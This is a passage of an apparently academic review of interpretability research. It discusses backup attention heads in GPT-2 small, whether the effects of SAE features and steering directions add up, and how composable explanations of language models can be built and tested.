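Gong and colleagues look for backup heads using conditional co-ablation, which scores each remaining head by how much the effect of removing it grows when the three name movers are also removed.

They measured each effect across the whole vocabulary, not only the two names. If removing a candidate changes the logit of token i by vᵢ, and pᵢ is that token's probability in the intact model, the size of the change is

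sum over tokens of pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)²

where v̄ is the average of the v's weighted by probability. Subtracting v̄ cancels any shift that all tokens share. Likely tokens count for more than unlikely ones.

To test the method, the researchers ranked the 141 remaining heads and measured how often a documented backup ranked above a head that was not one. A random order would score 0.5. Ranking heads by the effect of removing them from the intact model scored 0.603, and ranking them by their effect after the name movers were gone scored 0.758. Conditional co-ablation, which subtracts the first effect from the second, scored 0.941, so just over half of the gain over the intact-model ranking came from the subtraction.

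A general response to damage could produce the same ranking. To rule this out, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, harm to the task and overall change to the output. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an average score of 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of particular heads. Holding layer normalisation fixed raised the method's score to 0.983, so rescaling did not create the result.

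The backup labels favor methods that remove the name movers, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by doing the same and looking for heads whose direct effects then exceeded a cut-off. Gong and colleagues therefore built another reference set without removing anything. It contained five heads that attend and copy like name movers but contribute little in the intact model. Their method scored 0.983 on this set, while single removals scored 0.444.

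A further experiment tested whether the top-ranked heads compensate for the missing name movers. With the name movers removed, holding the top eight heads at their original outputs so that they couldn't respond lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads. Only four of the top eight were documented backups, though, so the ranking separates backups from most other heads better than it identifies the exact set.

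### Switches and counterweights

Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant components that activate when others fail. Ahmad and colleagues argue that many such components are counterweights, which constantly oppose an upstream component. Removing the upstream component leaves them with nothing to oppose, and the resulting change looks like a backup activating.

To tell the two accounts apart, they varied the strength of an upstream signal instead of deleting it. The task was to judge statements true or false. A dose λ of 1 leaves the signal as it is, 0 removes the difference between a true statement and its false partner, and −1 reverses it. A switch would stay flat until the signal became weak enough, while a counterweight should follow a straight line:

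effect of a downstream unit = own + γλ

Here γ is negative for a counterweight. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 68 of the 81 downstream units tested had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the effects at two intermediate doses fairly well.

The results from Gong and colleagues fit this account better than their own description of them does. When they weakened the name movers in steps of a quarter, the average harm from removing a backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The increases are almost equal, with no sign of a threshold.

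The downstream unit's effect is own when the upstream signal is at dose 0 and own + γ at full dose, where γ is the interaction between the unit and the signal. Because the unit's effect depends on the upstream signal, the effects aren't composable, even when the dose response is a straight line.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that the account may suit some heads better than others. It reports an experiment on Pythia-410M that removed ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, one at a time. Backup heads contributed more and more, while heads that suppress copied words almost stopped suppressing them. In a second experiment, the retrieval heads kept working, but selected later heads no longer received their output directly. The suppressing heads still suppressed less, but the backup heads did not contribute more. The backup heads therefore seem to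 respond through intermediate components, not simply to the missing input.

### Different heads under one name

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested how each of the eight backups interacts with the name movers, and the results only partly fit the name "backup". Wang and colleagues had found that four of the eight behave like name movers. For three of those four (L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0), removing the name movers changed the effect of removing the head by no more than 0.02. All three still have negative interactions with the network as a whole, so they overlap with some part of it, but apparently not with the name movers.

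Other backup heads do compensate when the name movers are removed. Removing L10H2 lowers the response by 0.05 in the intact model and by 0.31 once the name movers are gone. For L10H6 and L11H9, the drop grows by 0.10 and 0.07. L11H2 normally pushes the model toward the wrong name, and removing it from the intact model raises the response by 0.36, but removing it when the name movers are gone lowers the response by 0.24.

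These findings conflict with those of Gong and colleagues less than they seem to, because both studies find substantial compensation overall. The eight separate changes sum to about 1.06, and the comparable interaction between the two groups in the zero-ablation experiment was 0.72. The head-by-head results show that more than half of the compensation comes from L11H2, which is hardly a spare name mover.

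The choice of ablation could explain some of the remaining difference. Zero ablation makes a name mover write nothing, while patching from the corrupted prompt makes it write another name, such as "Anna", and later heads may respond to that name. If compensation follows a straight line, different ablations correspond to different doses, so they should change the size of the compensation but not create it in a head whose slope is zero.

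Other evidence suggests that the ablation is not the whole explanation. Gong and colleagues repeated their ranking with average, resampled and random replacement values and obtained scores of 0.961 to 0.974. But their averages and samples came from ordinary prompts for the task, so these tests did not reproduce Vaidyanathan and colleagues' patching. A direct test would measure the same eight heads on the same prompts under both ablations.

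The choice of response to measure may matter more than the choice of ablation. For every documented backup head, less than 1 per cent of the change that Gong and colleagues measured lay along the direction that separates "Mary" from "John". A head could therefore grow in importance on Gong and colleagues' measure without affecting the logit difference that Vaidyanathan and colleagues used. Wang and colleagues looked only at direct effects on the output, which later heads can offset.

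### Other tasks and larger models

GPT-2 small shows a similar mixture of dependence and overlap on a second task, in which it completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should favour endings above 32. Removing one early feed-forward block lowers the response by 0.374 and removing the next lowers it by 0.517, but removing both lowers it by 1.107, more than the sum of the separate effects (0.891). Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined six pairs of blocks. In two pairs, the blocks partly compensated for each other, while in the other four they depended on each other in series. Each pair showed the same relation under mean ablation and under patching from a corrupted prompt.

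Conditional co-ablation is less convincing outside the original circuit. Gong and colleagues compared its scores with direct measurements of repair for four sets of heads in GPT-2 small, using three kinds of prompt for each. The correlation was positive in 11 of 12 cases but averaged only 0.123.

They also tested eight other models with up to 8 billion parameters on repeating a random sequence of tokens. In each model, they removed four induction heads together with ten heads that their method chose. This did 1.9 to 22 times as much damage as removing the same four with ten random heads. But a gradient-based method that chooses heads without removing the first four did about as well on average (6.86 times the random damage, against 6.70). Ranking heads by single removals did better in three of the eight models. The experiment shows that the method finds important heads, but not that they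 were backups or that finding them required a conditional test.

There is better evidence that interactions themselves also occur in larger models. On the indirect-object task, the rank correlation between natural and pure effects fell from 0.509 in GPT-2 small to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. On the task about years, it fell from 0.513 to 0.10 in GPT-2 XL. Some of this fall could be because larger models have more heads with almost no effect, and the ranking of those heads means little.

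It is much less certain that the roles carry over to other models. Only GPT-2 small has a documented set of backup heads for this task, and Wang and colleagues found them by removing whole groups of heads, a method few researchers now use. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could interpret the interactions because heads with the same role behaved alike. They caution that the same measurements would mix several relationships in a model whose functions are spread over many components.

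## When the effects of features and steering directions add up

Attention heads in GPT-2 small often interact strongly, but SAE features in a single layer of a larger model mostly do not. Ma and colleagues tested three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. An additive formula usually predicted the response well when they removed features the models were already using, but the same kind of formula left most of the variation unexplained when they added steering directions.

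### Removing features from one layer

Ma and colleagues studied one layer in each of Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B, about two thirds to three quarters of the way through the model. For each of 1,000 prompts per behaviour, they tested 384 random subsets of the 16 most active features. The table gives the median SAR₁, the share of variance that the best additive formula leaves unexplained.

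| Behaviour | Gemma-3 4B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a name | 0.037 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| Making a verb agree with its subject | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.031 |
| Choosing a gendered pronoun | 0.035 | 0.049 | 0.082 |
| Recalling a fact | 0.053 | 0.055 | 0.077 |
| Identifying the indirect object | 0.042 | 0.015 | 0.042 |
| Making a greater-than comparison | 0.021 | 0.042 | 0.056 |

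On a typical prompt, the additive formula explains between 92 and 98.5 per cent of the variance. In all three models, recalling a fact was less additive than repeating a name or making a verb agree, but the order of the other behaviours varied. The residuals are small, but they are not rounding errors, because they fell below 10⁻¹² when the response was computed as a linear function of the activity.

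The low figures for the indirect object task are compatible with the large interactions among GPT-2 small's heads. Those heads feed into one another across layers, so removing one changes the output of others. The 16 features, by contrast, all contribute to the same vector, and removing one leaves the other 15 contributions unchanged, so any interaction has to arise in later layers.

If so, features nearer the output should interact less, and they usually did. Ma and colleagues compared an early and a late layer for three behaviours in each model, and the residual was lower at the late layer in eight of the nine cases. For repeating a name in Mistral-7B, the residual fell from 0.18 at layer 8 to 0.02 at layer 24. The exception was repeating a name in Llama-3.1 8B, where it fell from 0.20 at layer 8 to 0.04 at layer 21 but then rose to 0.26 at layer 27.

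### SAE features and rotated features

If the later layers were nearly linear, any set of directions would have additive effects, including meaningless ones. Ma and colleagues therefore compared the SAE features with random mixtures of the same features. Each mixture turns the 16 contributions into 16 new ones that span the same space and have the same total. With only three contributions, u, v and w, one such mixture is

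−⅓u + ⅔v + ⅔w,  ⅔u − ⅓v + ⅔w,  ⅔u + ⅔v − ⅓w

The new parts still sum to u + v + w. Because the mixing is a rotation, random subsets of the new parts also produce activations with the same average and overall spread as random subsets of the originals, so the rotated parts don't simply disturb the network more.

The SAE features had a lower median residual than the rotated features in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. The relative gap was widest for pronouns and verb agreement in Mistral-7B. For verb agreement, the residual was 0.022 for the SAE features and 0.120 for the rotated ones. The gap was very small in two cases. One was the greater-than comparison in Mistral-7B, where the medians were 0.065 and 0.066 and the SAE features did better on only 54 per cent of prompts.

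The choice of features affects how well the effects add up, since everything else in the comparison stayed the same. But the rotated parts had fairly additive effects too, with residuals between 0.02 and 0.18, so a formula built on arbitrary mixtures still explains at least 82 per cent of the variance. Most of the additivity comes from the network's behaviour over this range of activity rather than from the SAE.

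The SAE might also have an advantage simply because one of the 16 features produces almost the whole response. The response would then take only two values, one with the feature and one without it, and an additive formula fits any two values perfectly, however nonlinear the network is. A rotation would spread that feature over all 16 parts, which would expose the nonlinearity. The comparison doesn't distinguish this explanation from the idea that SAE features match the units the network computes with.

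Reconstruction quality, the usual measure of SAE quality, is a poor predictor of whether an SAE's features compose. Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs for the same layer of Gemma-3 1B, measuring how often the additive formula wrongly predicted whether a subset would raise or lower the response relative to the intact run. Across prompts, the frequency of these errors correlated with SAR₁ at 0.27 to 0.43, but with the SAE's reconstruction error at only −0.11 to −0.01.

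### What pairs of features contribute

Adding a term for each of the 120 pairs of features improved the predictions in all 18 combinations. Ma and colleagues evaluated the predictions mainly by rank fidelity, the correlation between the predicted and actual order of subsets not used for fitting. Average rank fidelity rose from 0.9782 to 0.9959.

The gain from pair terms matters more for some uses than for others, though it looks small on an already excellent score. When the additive formula was used to pick the subset with the highest predicted response, the chosen subset fell short of the best one by 2.7 per cent of the range between best and worst. Pair terms reduced the shortfall to 0.5 per cent. On the indirect object task in Gemma-3 4B, the additive formula was wrong about the direction of change from the intact run for 12.8 per cent of subsets, and pair terms reduced this to 5.1 per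 cent.

A formula with 120 extra coefficients has more freedom to fit, so Ma and colleagues also replaced the pair terms with 120 randomly chosen terms for groups of three features. The pair terms gave better predictions in every combination. In Mistral-7B, they accounted for 76 to 87 per cent of the additive formula's residual in five of the six behaviours. In Gemma-3 4B, they accounted for only 28 per cent for the greater-than comparison.

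### Steering with sixteen directions

For the steering experiment, Ma and colleagues took 16 directions that other researchers had published for improving Llama-3.1 8B's answers on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. They applied each direction at a different layer, between layer 12 and layer 30, with a fixed strength. For each of 1,024 combinations of directions, they measured the share of 1,400 questions that the model answered correctly. They then fitted the formulas on half of the combinations and tested them on the rest.

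| Formula | Residual | Rank fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| With pair terms | 0.39 | 0.78 |

An additive formula thus explains only about a third of the variation in accuracy. Its rank fidelity is 0.59, so it also predicts the best combination poorly. An engineer who tuned each direction separately and then switched on all the helpful ones could easily end up with a mediocre set.

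The results varied widely between subjects. The additive residual was 0.22 in engineering but above 0.9 in chemistry and physics, where the separate effects predicted almost nothing. Adding pair terms helped most in chemistry, where it raised rank fidelity from 0.32 to 0.71. In five subjects, including law and mathematics, it increased the residual. This can happen without any change in how the directions interact, because estimating 137 coefficients from 512 combinations adds error.

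### Why removal might compose better

The two experiments differ in several ways, and it has not been established which of these differences cause the gap between residuals of about 0.05 and 0.64. Ma and colleagues tested the influence of size, number and depth, but mostly with removals.

Halving the size of removals usually lowered the residual, so their size matters. Steering directions may simply push the network further than removals do, but nobody has varied their strength in this experiment.

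Steering with more directions also raised the residual, from 0.26 with 6 directions to 0.79 with 20. For removals in Gemma-3 1B, going from 6 features to 20 raised the residual on the greater-than comparison from 0.046 to 0.087. But both main experiments used 16 features or directions, so the number alone can't explain the difference between their results. The steering figures are rough. The same 16 directions gave a residual of 0.78 in this test, which used fewer combinations, and 0.64 in the main experiment.

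Depth could explain part of the gap. The first steering direction is applied at layer 12, so its effects pass through more of the network than those of a feature removed at layer 21. When Ma and colleagues removed features from layer 8 of the same model, the residuals rose to between 0.20 and 0.32, depending on the behaviour, but were still no more than half the steering residual.

The other explanations are conjecture. One is that the directions are applied at 16 different layers, so they act partly in sequence, as the attention heads do, whereas the removed features all came from one layer.

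Another possible explanation is that the steering experiment counted right answers instead of measuring logits. Two directions can then change an answer together when neither does alone, even if their effects on the logits add exactly. Averaging over many questions should smooth out these sudden changes, because different questions need pushes of different sizes, so the residual should be smaller over more questions. But the average residual for single subjects, with 100 questions each, was 0.63, almost the same as for all 1,400 questions. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, since additive effects that cancel between subjects could hide the smoothing.

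Steering may also put the network into states that it never reaches on real text, where its behaviour is less regular. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) gives this idea some indirect support. When the context determined how strongly each direction acted, the model kept more of its general knowledge than with constant strengths, and its internal activity stayed closer to that of a model following a written instruction.

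However, strong steering doesn't always destroy additivity. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, steered Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B with pairs of SAE features from a middle layer. They set each feature to a multiple of its largest value in the training data, five times by default. The sum of the two separate effects predicted the joint effect with an R² (the share of variation predicted) between 0.93 and 1.00. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, found that steering vectors can also be combined by simple addition under other conditions, and that this works best when each vector is added at its own best layer and strength and the vectors are nearly perpendicular.

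Unfamiliar states alone are therefore unlikely to be the cause. The pairs in *From Isolation to Entanglement* also differ in number from the MMLU-Pro directions and, unlike them, share one layer and have a graded response. Adding the 16 published directions in one layer and measuring logits would show how much these differences matter.

### Additive effects with side effects

The pairs of features that Mueller and colleagues tested had additive effects, but most of the features were poor at changing one concept without changing others. The researchers generated sentences from a grammar that controlled four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. For each value of each concept, such as positive sentiment, they steered with the SAE feature that seemed to influence it most. They then used probes on the model's last layer to see which concepts had changed.

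Steering usually raised the intended value, but it also changed many unrelated ones. Mueller and colleagues scored this by dividing the change in the intended value by the total change in the values of other concepts. The average score for standard SAEs was 0.30 in Pythia-70M and 0.25 in Gemma-2-2B. A score of 0.25 means that the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. For a sentiment feature, which has eight unrelated values, each would change about half as much as the intended one on average. The best features scored far higher, so at least some concepts can be steered with few side effects.

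A small example explains how effects can add without being separate. Let a and b be the strengths of two perpendicular directions, and suppose the later layers compute

sentiment = 2a + b  and  tense = a + 2b

Setting a to 1 raises sentiment by 2 and tense by 1. Setting b to 1 raises sentiment by 1 and tense by 2. Setting both raises each concept by 3, exactly the sum of the separate effects. The directions don't overlap or interact, but each one changes both concepts because the later layers use both directions to compute each concept.

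Mueller and colleagues call such features disjoint but not independent. By disjoint they mean that the features act on separate subspaces, and they test for this by checking whether the effects add. But additive effects don't establish that the subspaces are separate, because two features with the same direction would also have additive effects if the rest of the network were affine.

Additivity is useful even when features have side effects, because it lets one correct for them. In the example, a = 2 and b = −1 raise sentiment by 3 and leave tense unchanged. The correction works only if effects are also proportional to strength, and SAE features don't normally take negative values, so it would have to be tested on a real model. Without additivity, one couldn't predict what a combination does even from a complete list of side effects.

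The features had looked well separated before the steering tests. Most were sensitive to only one concept, although each concept was spread over at least ten features. Knowing only what activates each feature would have given no reason to expect the interference.

### Swapping a country and a question

A stricter test of combination is whether two changes together produce an answer that neither produces alone. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, ran this test on Gemma-2-2B. They linked SAE features in neighbouring layers whose activity rose and fell together across the words of a prompt, which gave modules such as one for China and one for the idea of a capital city.

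Asked for the capital of China, the model answers "Beijing". Deng and colleagues then removed some modules and amplified others:

- Replacing the China module with the Nigeria module changed the answer to "Abuja".
- Replacing the capital module with the language module changed it to "Chinese".
- Making both replacements changed it to "English", the official language of Nigeria.

They repeated this for three facts about each of ten countries. They did the same for translating English words into Spanish, French or German, and for transforming verbs, for example into the past tense or an antonym. In the table, the concept is the country, word or verb, and the relation is the kind of fact, translation or transformation requested.

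| Task | Concept swapped | Relation swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb transformation | 48% | 23% | 19% |

If the two swaps failed independently, the success rate for both together would be the product of their separate rates. For country facts the product is 89 per cent, close to the actual 90. For translation it is 74 per cent, ten points above the actual rate, so the swaps seem to interfere a little. The verb task mostly failed because swapping in the relation "synonym", "antonym" or "past tense" never worked, even with the verb left alone.

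These rates are based on counts of answers and do not measure whether the effects on the logits add. But additive effects on the logits would be enough to produce the pattern. For example, every word could get 3 points if it fits the active country and 3 more if it fits the active relation.

| Swapped | Beijing | Abuja | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Country | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
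| Relation | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Both | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Each swap alone raises the score of "English" by 3, and both together raise it by 6, so the effects add up exactly. If we instead measured whether the model answers "English", neither swap would have an effect alone, but both together would change the answer, as in an AND rule. The coactivation results therefore show that the modules can be recombined, but leave open whether their effects add up.

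Swapping whole modules worked better than swapping single features. When Deng and colleagues swapped only the most influential feature of each module, the success rates for country facts fell to 83 per cent for either swap alone and 75 per cent for both together. However, the researchers chose the modules by hand, and for country facts they looked for ones whose removal changed the model's predictions in a sensible way. The success rates are therefore weaker evidence of what an automatic search would find.

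### Features that switch off in combination

Deng and colleagues also benefited from using stable features. Their module for a country contained only the features that appeared for that country in all three kinds of question. SAE features are generally less stable, which limits how far effects measured on one prompt apply to another.

In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested the natural assumption that an SAE's active features list the properties of the thing being described. If so, the features active on "shovel" should stay active in "yellow shovel", and some features for "yellow" should become active too. For the test, they built 200 sequences of phrases by putting up to five adjectives in front of a noun, and recorded which features were active on the noun each time.

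Typically, between 20 and 60 per cent of the noun's original features switched off. The share grew as the researchers added adjectives, and it was often higher in later layers. Part of the loss is due to a strict definition, which counts a feature as lost even if it was barely active to begin with. An SAE can pass this test in principle, since sufficiently wide SAEs kept nearly all the expected features when Bolik and colleagues built artificial activity by adding known directions.

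They examined two common explanations for the loss. The first is that SAE directions are not exactly perpendicular, so the adjective could disturb the noun's features by accident. But the losses seemed too large and too structured for that. The second is absorption, in which a specific feature, such as one for yellow tools, replaces a general one for tools. SAEs designed to reduce absorption showed much the same pattern, so absorption is unlikely to be the main cause.

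In the middle layers, about 60 per cent of the lost features had been active at an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself. Most of these had faded to around zero by the time they were lost, with few signs that the model had actively suppressed them. A feature can therefore disappear from the list at one layer after the model has already used it.

Bolik and colleagues measured which features are present but did not intervene on them, so a lost feature may have had little effect on the output. But Ma and colleagues chose the 16 most active features separately for each prompt, and each additive formula holds only for its own prompt. If adding one adjective replaces a third of the features, a formula fitted to "shovel" has no terms for many of the features in "yellow shovel". So even if effects add up on every prompt, formulas fitted to old prompts may not predict the effects on a new one.

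### A sum that works at one position

Combining properties is also what a user does by writing "As a doctor, review this plan". Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, tested whether a persona and a task make separate contributions to the residual stream. For each pair, Xu ran four prompts: a neutral one, one with only the persona, one with only the task, and one with both. If h stands for the activity at a given layer and position, the additive prediction for the combined prompt is

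h(neutral) + [h(persona) − h(neutral)] + [h(task) − h(neutral)]

Xu replaced the real vector with this summed one while the model ran on the combined prompt, then compared the predictions for the next ten tokens with those of the unmodified run. Xu measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical. This tests whether the summed vector can replace the real one. It differs slightly from testing composability, because it adds up activity rather than effects on the output.

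At the last position of the prompt, the effects added up in the earlier layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small instruction-following model. For 12 short combinations, such as Karl Marx writing a haiku about Monday mornings, the median divergence was 0.0004 at layer 6 and 0.033 at layer 10, then rose to 0.37 at layer 14 and 1.37 at layer 18. The pattern was similar for the first two tokens of the answer, in two Qwen models, and for 48 combinations with longer personas.

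However, a low divergence could mean either that the summed vector closely matches the real one or that the vector at that position has little effect, because the model can attend to the words of the prompt. A further experiment suggests the second explanation, at least for the persona. Xu generated 80-token answers for 24 combinations and looked for words typical of the persona, such as "symptoms" for a doctor.

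| Condition | Answers with a typical word |
|---|---|
| Combined prompt, untouched | 16 of 24 |
| Summed vector at the last position | 14 of 24 |
| Persona contribution subtracted at the last position | 15 of 24 |
| Task prompt without the persona | 1 of 24 |

Subtracting the persona's contribution did no more damage than inserting the sum, so the persona must have influenced the answer by another route. Only deleting the persona from the prompt made its typical words disappear. That other route could explain the second row, which Xu takes as a sign that the sum preserves the persona.

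If the summed vector carried the persona, inserting it into a prompt with no persona should bring the answer closer to the one the full prompt produces. Inserting it at layer 14 reduced the median divergence from that answer only slightly, from 3.05 to 2.84. Inserting the real vector from the combined prompt reduced it to 2.64. The sum therefore achieved about half the improvement of the real vector, which itself closed only 13 per cent of the gap. Inserting the sum at several layers at once did not help, and with seven or more layers most of the small improvement vanished.

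This is probably because a transformer attends to all earlier positions each time it generates a token. The persona's words in the prompt stay available throughout the answer, and no single vector at the end of the prompt can replace them. The persona and the task combine almost additively at the end of the prompt, but the persona's contribution there is not necessary for the persona's typical words to appear in the answer, and it is not enough to make the rest of the answer follow the persona.

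## Whether an explanation needs parts that compose

The model raises the score of "Prize" when the "Nobel" and "Peace" features are both present. This short rule explains the features' effects and correctly predicts every combination of the two, even though the effects are not additive. Additivity makes combinations easier to predict, but a correct explanation may not need it. How much separability a researcher should require depends partly on whether they want to edit and reuse the parts or only to know what the network computes.

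### Removing parts in any combination

The best reason to require separable parts is that researchers need to combine explanations. Someone might explain how a model closes a bracket in one sentence and how it chooses a pronoun in another. If explanations like these stop working when combined, explaining more sentences never leads to an explanation of the whole model.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, build this requirement into a method called parameter decomposition, which splits up a network's weights instead of its activity. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices:

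W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

In each part, v determines what is read from the incoming activity and u determines what is written. Δ is the remainder not captured by the other terms, and training keeps it small. A separate network scores each part's importance at each token from 0 to 1. Training pushes these scores down so that few parts count as important, but it also penalises any change in the model's output when the unimportant parts are missing.

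The output has to survive the removal of unimportant parts in any combination, including partial removals. If K is the set of important parts on some input, then for every set R of unimportant parts

output(K and R) ≈ output(all parts)

Removing all the unimportant parts at once tests only the case where R is empty. Suppose one part adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so both count as unimportant under the weaker test. But they are important under the stricter test, because removing only one shifts the logit by 3.

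Bushnaq and colleagues give an extreme example of how the weaker test can fail. They describe a decomposition with one invented part for each training text. Each part produces the model's output on its text by itself and is counted as important only there. One leftover part makes the sum of all the parts equal the real weights. When the parts counted as unimportant are removed, this decomposition reproduces the model perfectly on every training text, but it is only a lookup table and contains no information about how the model works. The stricter test rejects it because leaving some of the other invented parts in place would disturb the output.

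Explanations that pass the stricter test can also be combined. If the parts in S₁ explain one input and those in S₂ explain another, then keeping both sets should reproduce the model's output on both inputs. The parts found only in S₂ are unimportant on the first input, so keeping them should not change the output there.

This requirement differs from composability. The two parts that cancel have perfectly additive effects, but neither can be removed alone. The important parts can interact in any way, so an AND gate meets the requirement as long as both of its inputs count as important. An OR gate meets it if just one input counts as important, because removing the other leaves the output unchanged. A part can therefore count as important without being necessary.

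Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 parts in use, an average of 205 of which were important at each token. Random partial removals of unimportant parts raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.84. Removing every part with an importance of one half or less raised it to 3.02, which the original model had reached after 8 per cent of its training.

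They could not try every combination of removals, so they also searched for the ones that changed the output most, adjusting the removals step by step. The table gives the KL divergence from the original model's predictions.

| Steps of search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts are therefore essential to the model. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but not complete robustness, because a thorough search can find many unused parts whose tiny amounts of noise add up. They say they do not know how much is enough, and suggest considering which parts a researcher would realistically remove. That is sensible for editing a model, but less helpful for joining thousands of explanations, since nobody knows in advance which combinations that will involve.

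### Explanations that contain an AND gate

Causal abstraction instead treats an explanation as a small causal model with its own variables, and matches each variable to something inside the network. The explanation is good if changing a variable has the same effect as making the matching change in the network. Gauderis and colleagues credit this account of interpretability to Geiger and colleagues (2025).

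The "Nobel" and "Peace" rule predicts that removing either feature, or both, removes the whole effect. If that happens in the network, the explanation passes, even though the effects of removing each feature separately don't sum to the effect of removing both.

On this view, people who require additive parts mistake a convenient kind of formula for a correct explanation. Networks can compute logical rules and carry out steps in sequence, and an accurate account of either will contain parts whose combined effect isn't the sum of their separate effects. The explanation still has to predict what happens when several variables change at once, but it can use any rule to do so.

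The weakness of causal abstraction is that researchers are free to choose how they match an explanation to a network. Gauderis and colleagues cite a result by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that any explanation can be matched to any network unless we assume that networks represent variables linearly. A sufficiently complicated matching rule could extract the two words from the network's activity and compute the AND itself, even if the network never did. Agreement between the explanation and the network is therefore informative only when the matching rule is simple. Researchers also need a hypothesis to test, and causal abstraction doesn't provide a way to find one.

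### Interactions as findings

Some researchers would even treat interactions as part of what they are trying to discover. In GPT-2 small, for example, interactions showed which attention heads work in series and which overlap.

The argument for this view is that interactions are easy to hide. If a researcher merges "Nobel" and "Peace" into one larger part, no interaction between them remains, but the explanation no longer shows that the model checks for two things. In the extreme case, the whole network is a single part with no interactions. Bushnaq and colleagues give this case as their reason for requiring simple parts. A lack of interactions therefore counts in an explanation's favor only if its parts are small.

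Bushnaq and colleagues also say that their explanations are incomplete because they leave out interactions. Their graphs show how strongly one part influences another on a given input, but not the nonlinear functions through which several parts jointly produce a result. In a preliminary analysis, these interactions looked simpler than they could have been. The researchers suspect their training is responsible, since it is hard to make many parts removable if many of them interact. If so, requiring removable parts would make interactions easier to study, because there would be fewer to interpret.

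However, some interactions depend on the scale a researcher chooses for the response, as with odds and log-odds, so not every interaction is a discovery about the network.

### Describing each part correctly

The compositional interpretability that Gauderis and colleagues propose is closest to causal abstraction, but it puts more demands on the individual parts. It separates a model's structure, drawn as boxes and wires, from the function that each box computes. A researcher can then arrive at a description of a box in two ways, from its place in the structure or from its behaviour. The commuting condition requires the two to agree for every box:

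description from structure = description from behaviour

Suppose a researcher calls an attention head a name mover because it sits late in the model and receives the same signals as the known name movers. If the head lowers the name's score, as the negative name movers do, the label contradicts the head's effect and the explanation fails. A description based only on behaviour is also inadequate, because it would be the same for two models that reach the same answers by different mechanisms.

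Empty descriptions can easily satisfy the condition, since "a mathematical function" is true of every box. Gauderis and colleagues therefore add that someone should be able to reconstruct each box's function from its description, to within a chosen tolerance. Suppose one box in a model adds 3 to a number and the next subtracts 3. An explanation in which both boxes do nothing is right about the model as a whole but wrong about each box. The weaker removal test has the same flaw, because it misses two parts that cancel.

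Additivity requires none of this. Testing for it only involves comparing a model's responses with various parts present or absent, so it can hold for parts that nobody can describe. For instance, random mixtures of SAE features had fairly additive effects on the models that Ma and colleagues tested. Conversely, the earlier pair of parts, which multiply by 2 and then by 4, satisfy the condition when described that way, but their effects don't add.

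Many sets of boxes can satisfy the condition for the same model, and Gauderis and colleagues prefer the one with the shortest description. Their worked example is a linear classifier that takes 64 inputs and identifies an animal and its colour. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each box or wire. Describing the classifier as one box takes 2,096 bits. Splitting it into three boxes, two of which share an intermediate result, takes 1,824. Removing an unneeded wire from the animal pathway to the colour box reduces the total to 1,744. Preferring short descriptions therefore leads to separable parts when the function allows them, but does not require them.

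Gauderis and colleagues argue that reconstructing every part also reconstructs the whole, but this is guaranteed only if the reconstructions are exact. An error of 0.01 in one part grows to about 10 if ten later parts each double their input. Accurate descriptions of every part of a deep network could therefore combine into a poor description of the whole, so researchers still need to test the assembled explanation.

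### Joining whole circuits

If good parts are reusable, it should be possible to join circuits for separate tasks. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, were among the first to try this. They trained a transformer with about 58 million parameters on ten operations on strings of symbols, such as reversing or repeating them. For each operation, they found a circuit of neurons that could do the task while every other neuron stayed at its average value. They then joined pairs of circuits by keeping every neuron in either one.

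The most striking result was for "echo", which copies a string and then writes its last symbol again. Neither the circuit for repeating a string nor the one for reversing it could do this alone, but together they were right 78 per cent of the time. Combining the circuits for reversing a string and for swapping its first and last symbols also improved performance on a third operation, but only to 33 per cent.

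The echo result does not necessarily mean that each circuit contributed half of the operation. The input names the operation, and the full model already performs echo with over 95 per cent accuracy, so any large enough set of neurons might recover some of that ability. Adding a random set of neurons to one circuit, equal in size to the other circuit, would test this.

Joining circuits could also make them worse at their original tasks. The circuit for reversing strings was 96 per cent accurate at that task, but its union with the circuit for swapping symbols was only 45 per cent accurate at it. By Bushnaq and colleagues' standard, the additional neurons should have made no difference. Some of the damage may come from the neurons outside the union. Mondorf and colleagues held these at their average values for the first circuit's task, whichever task was being tested.

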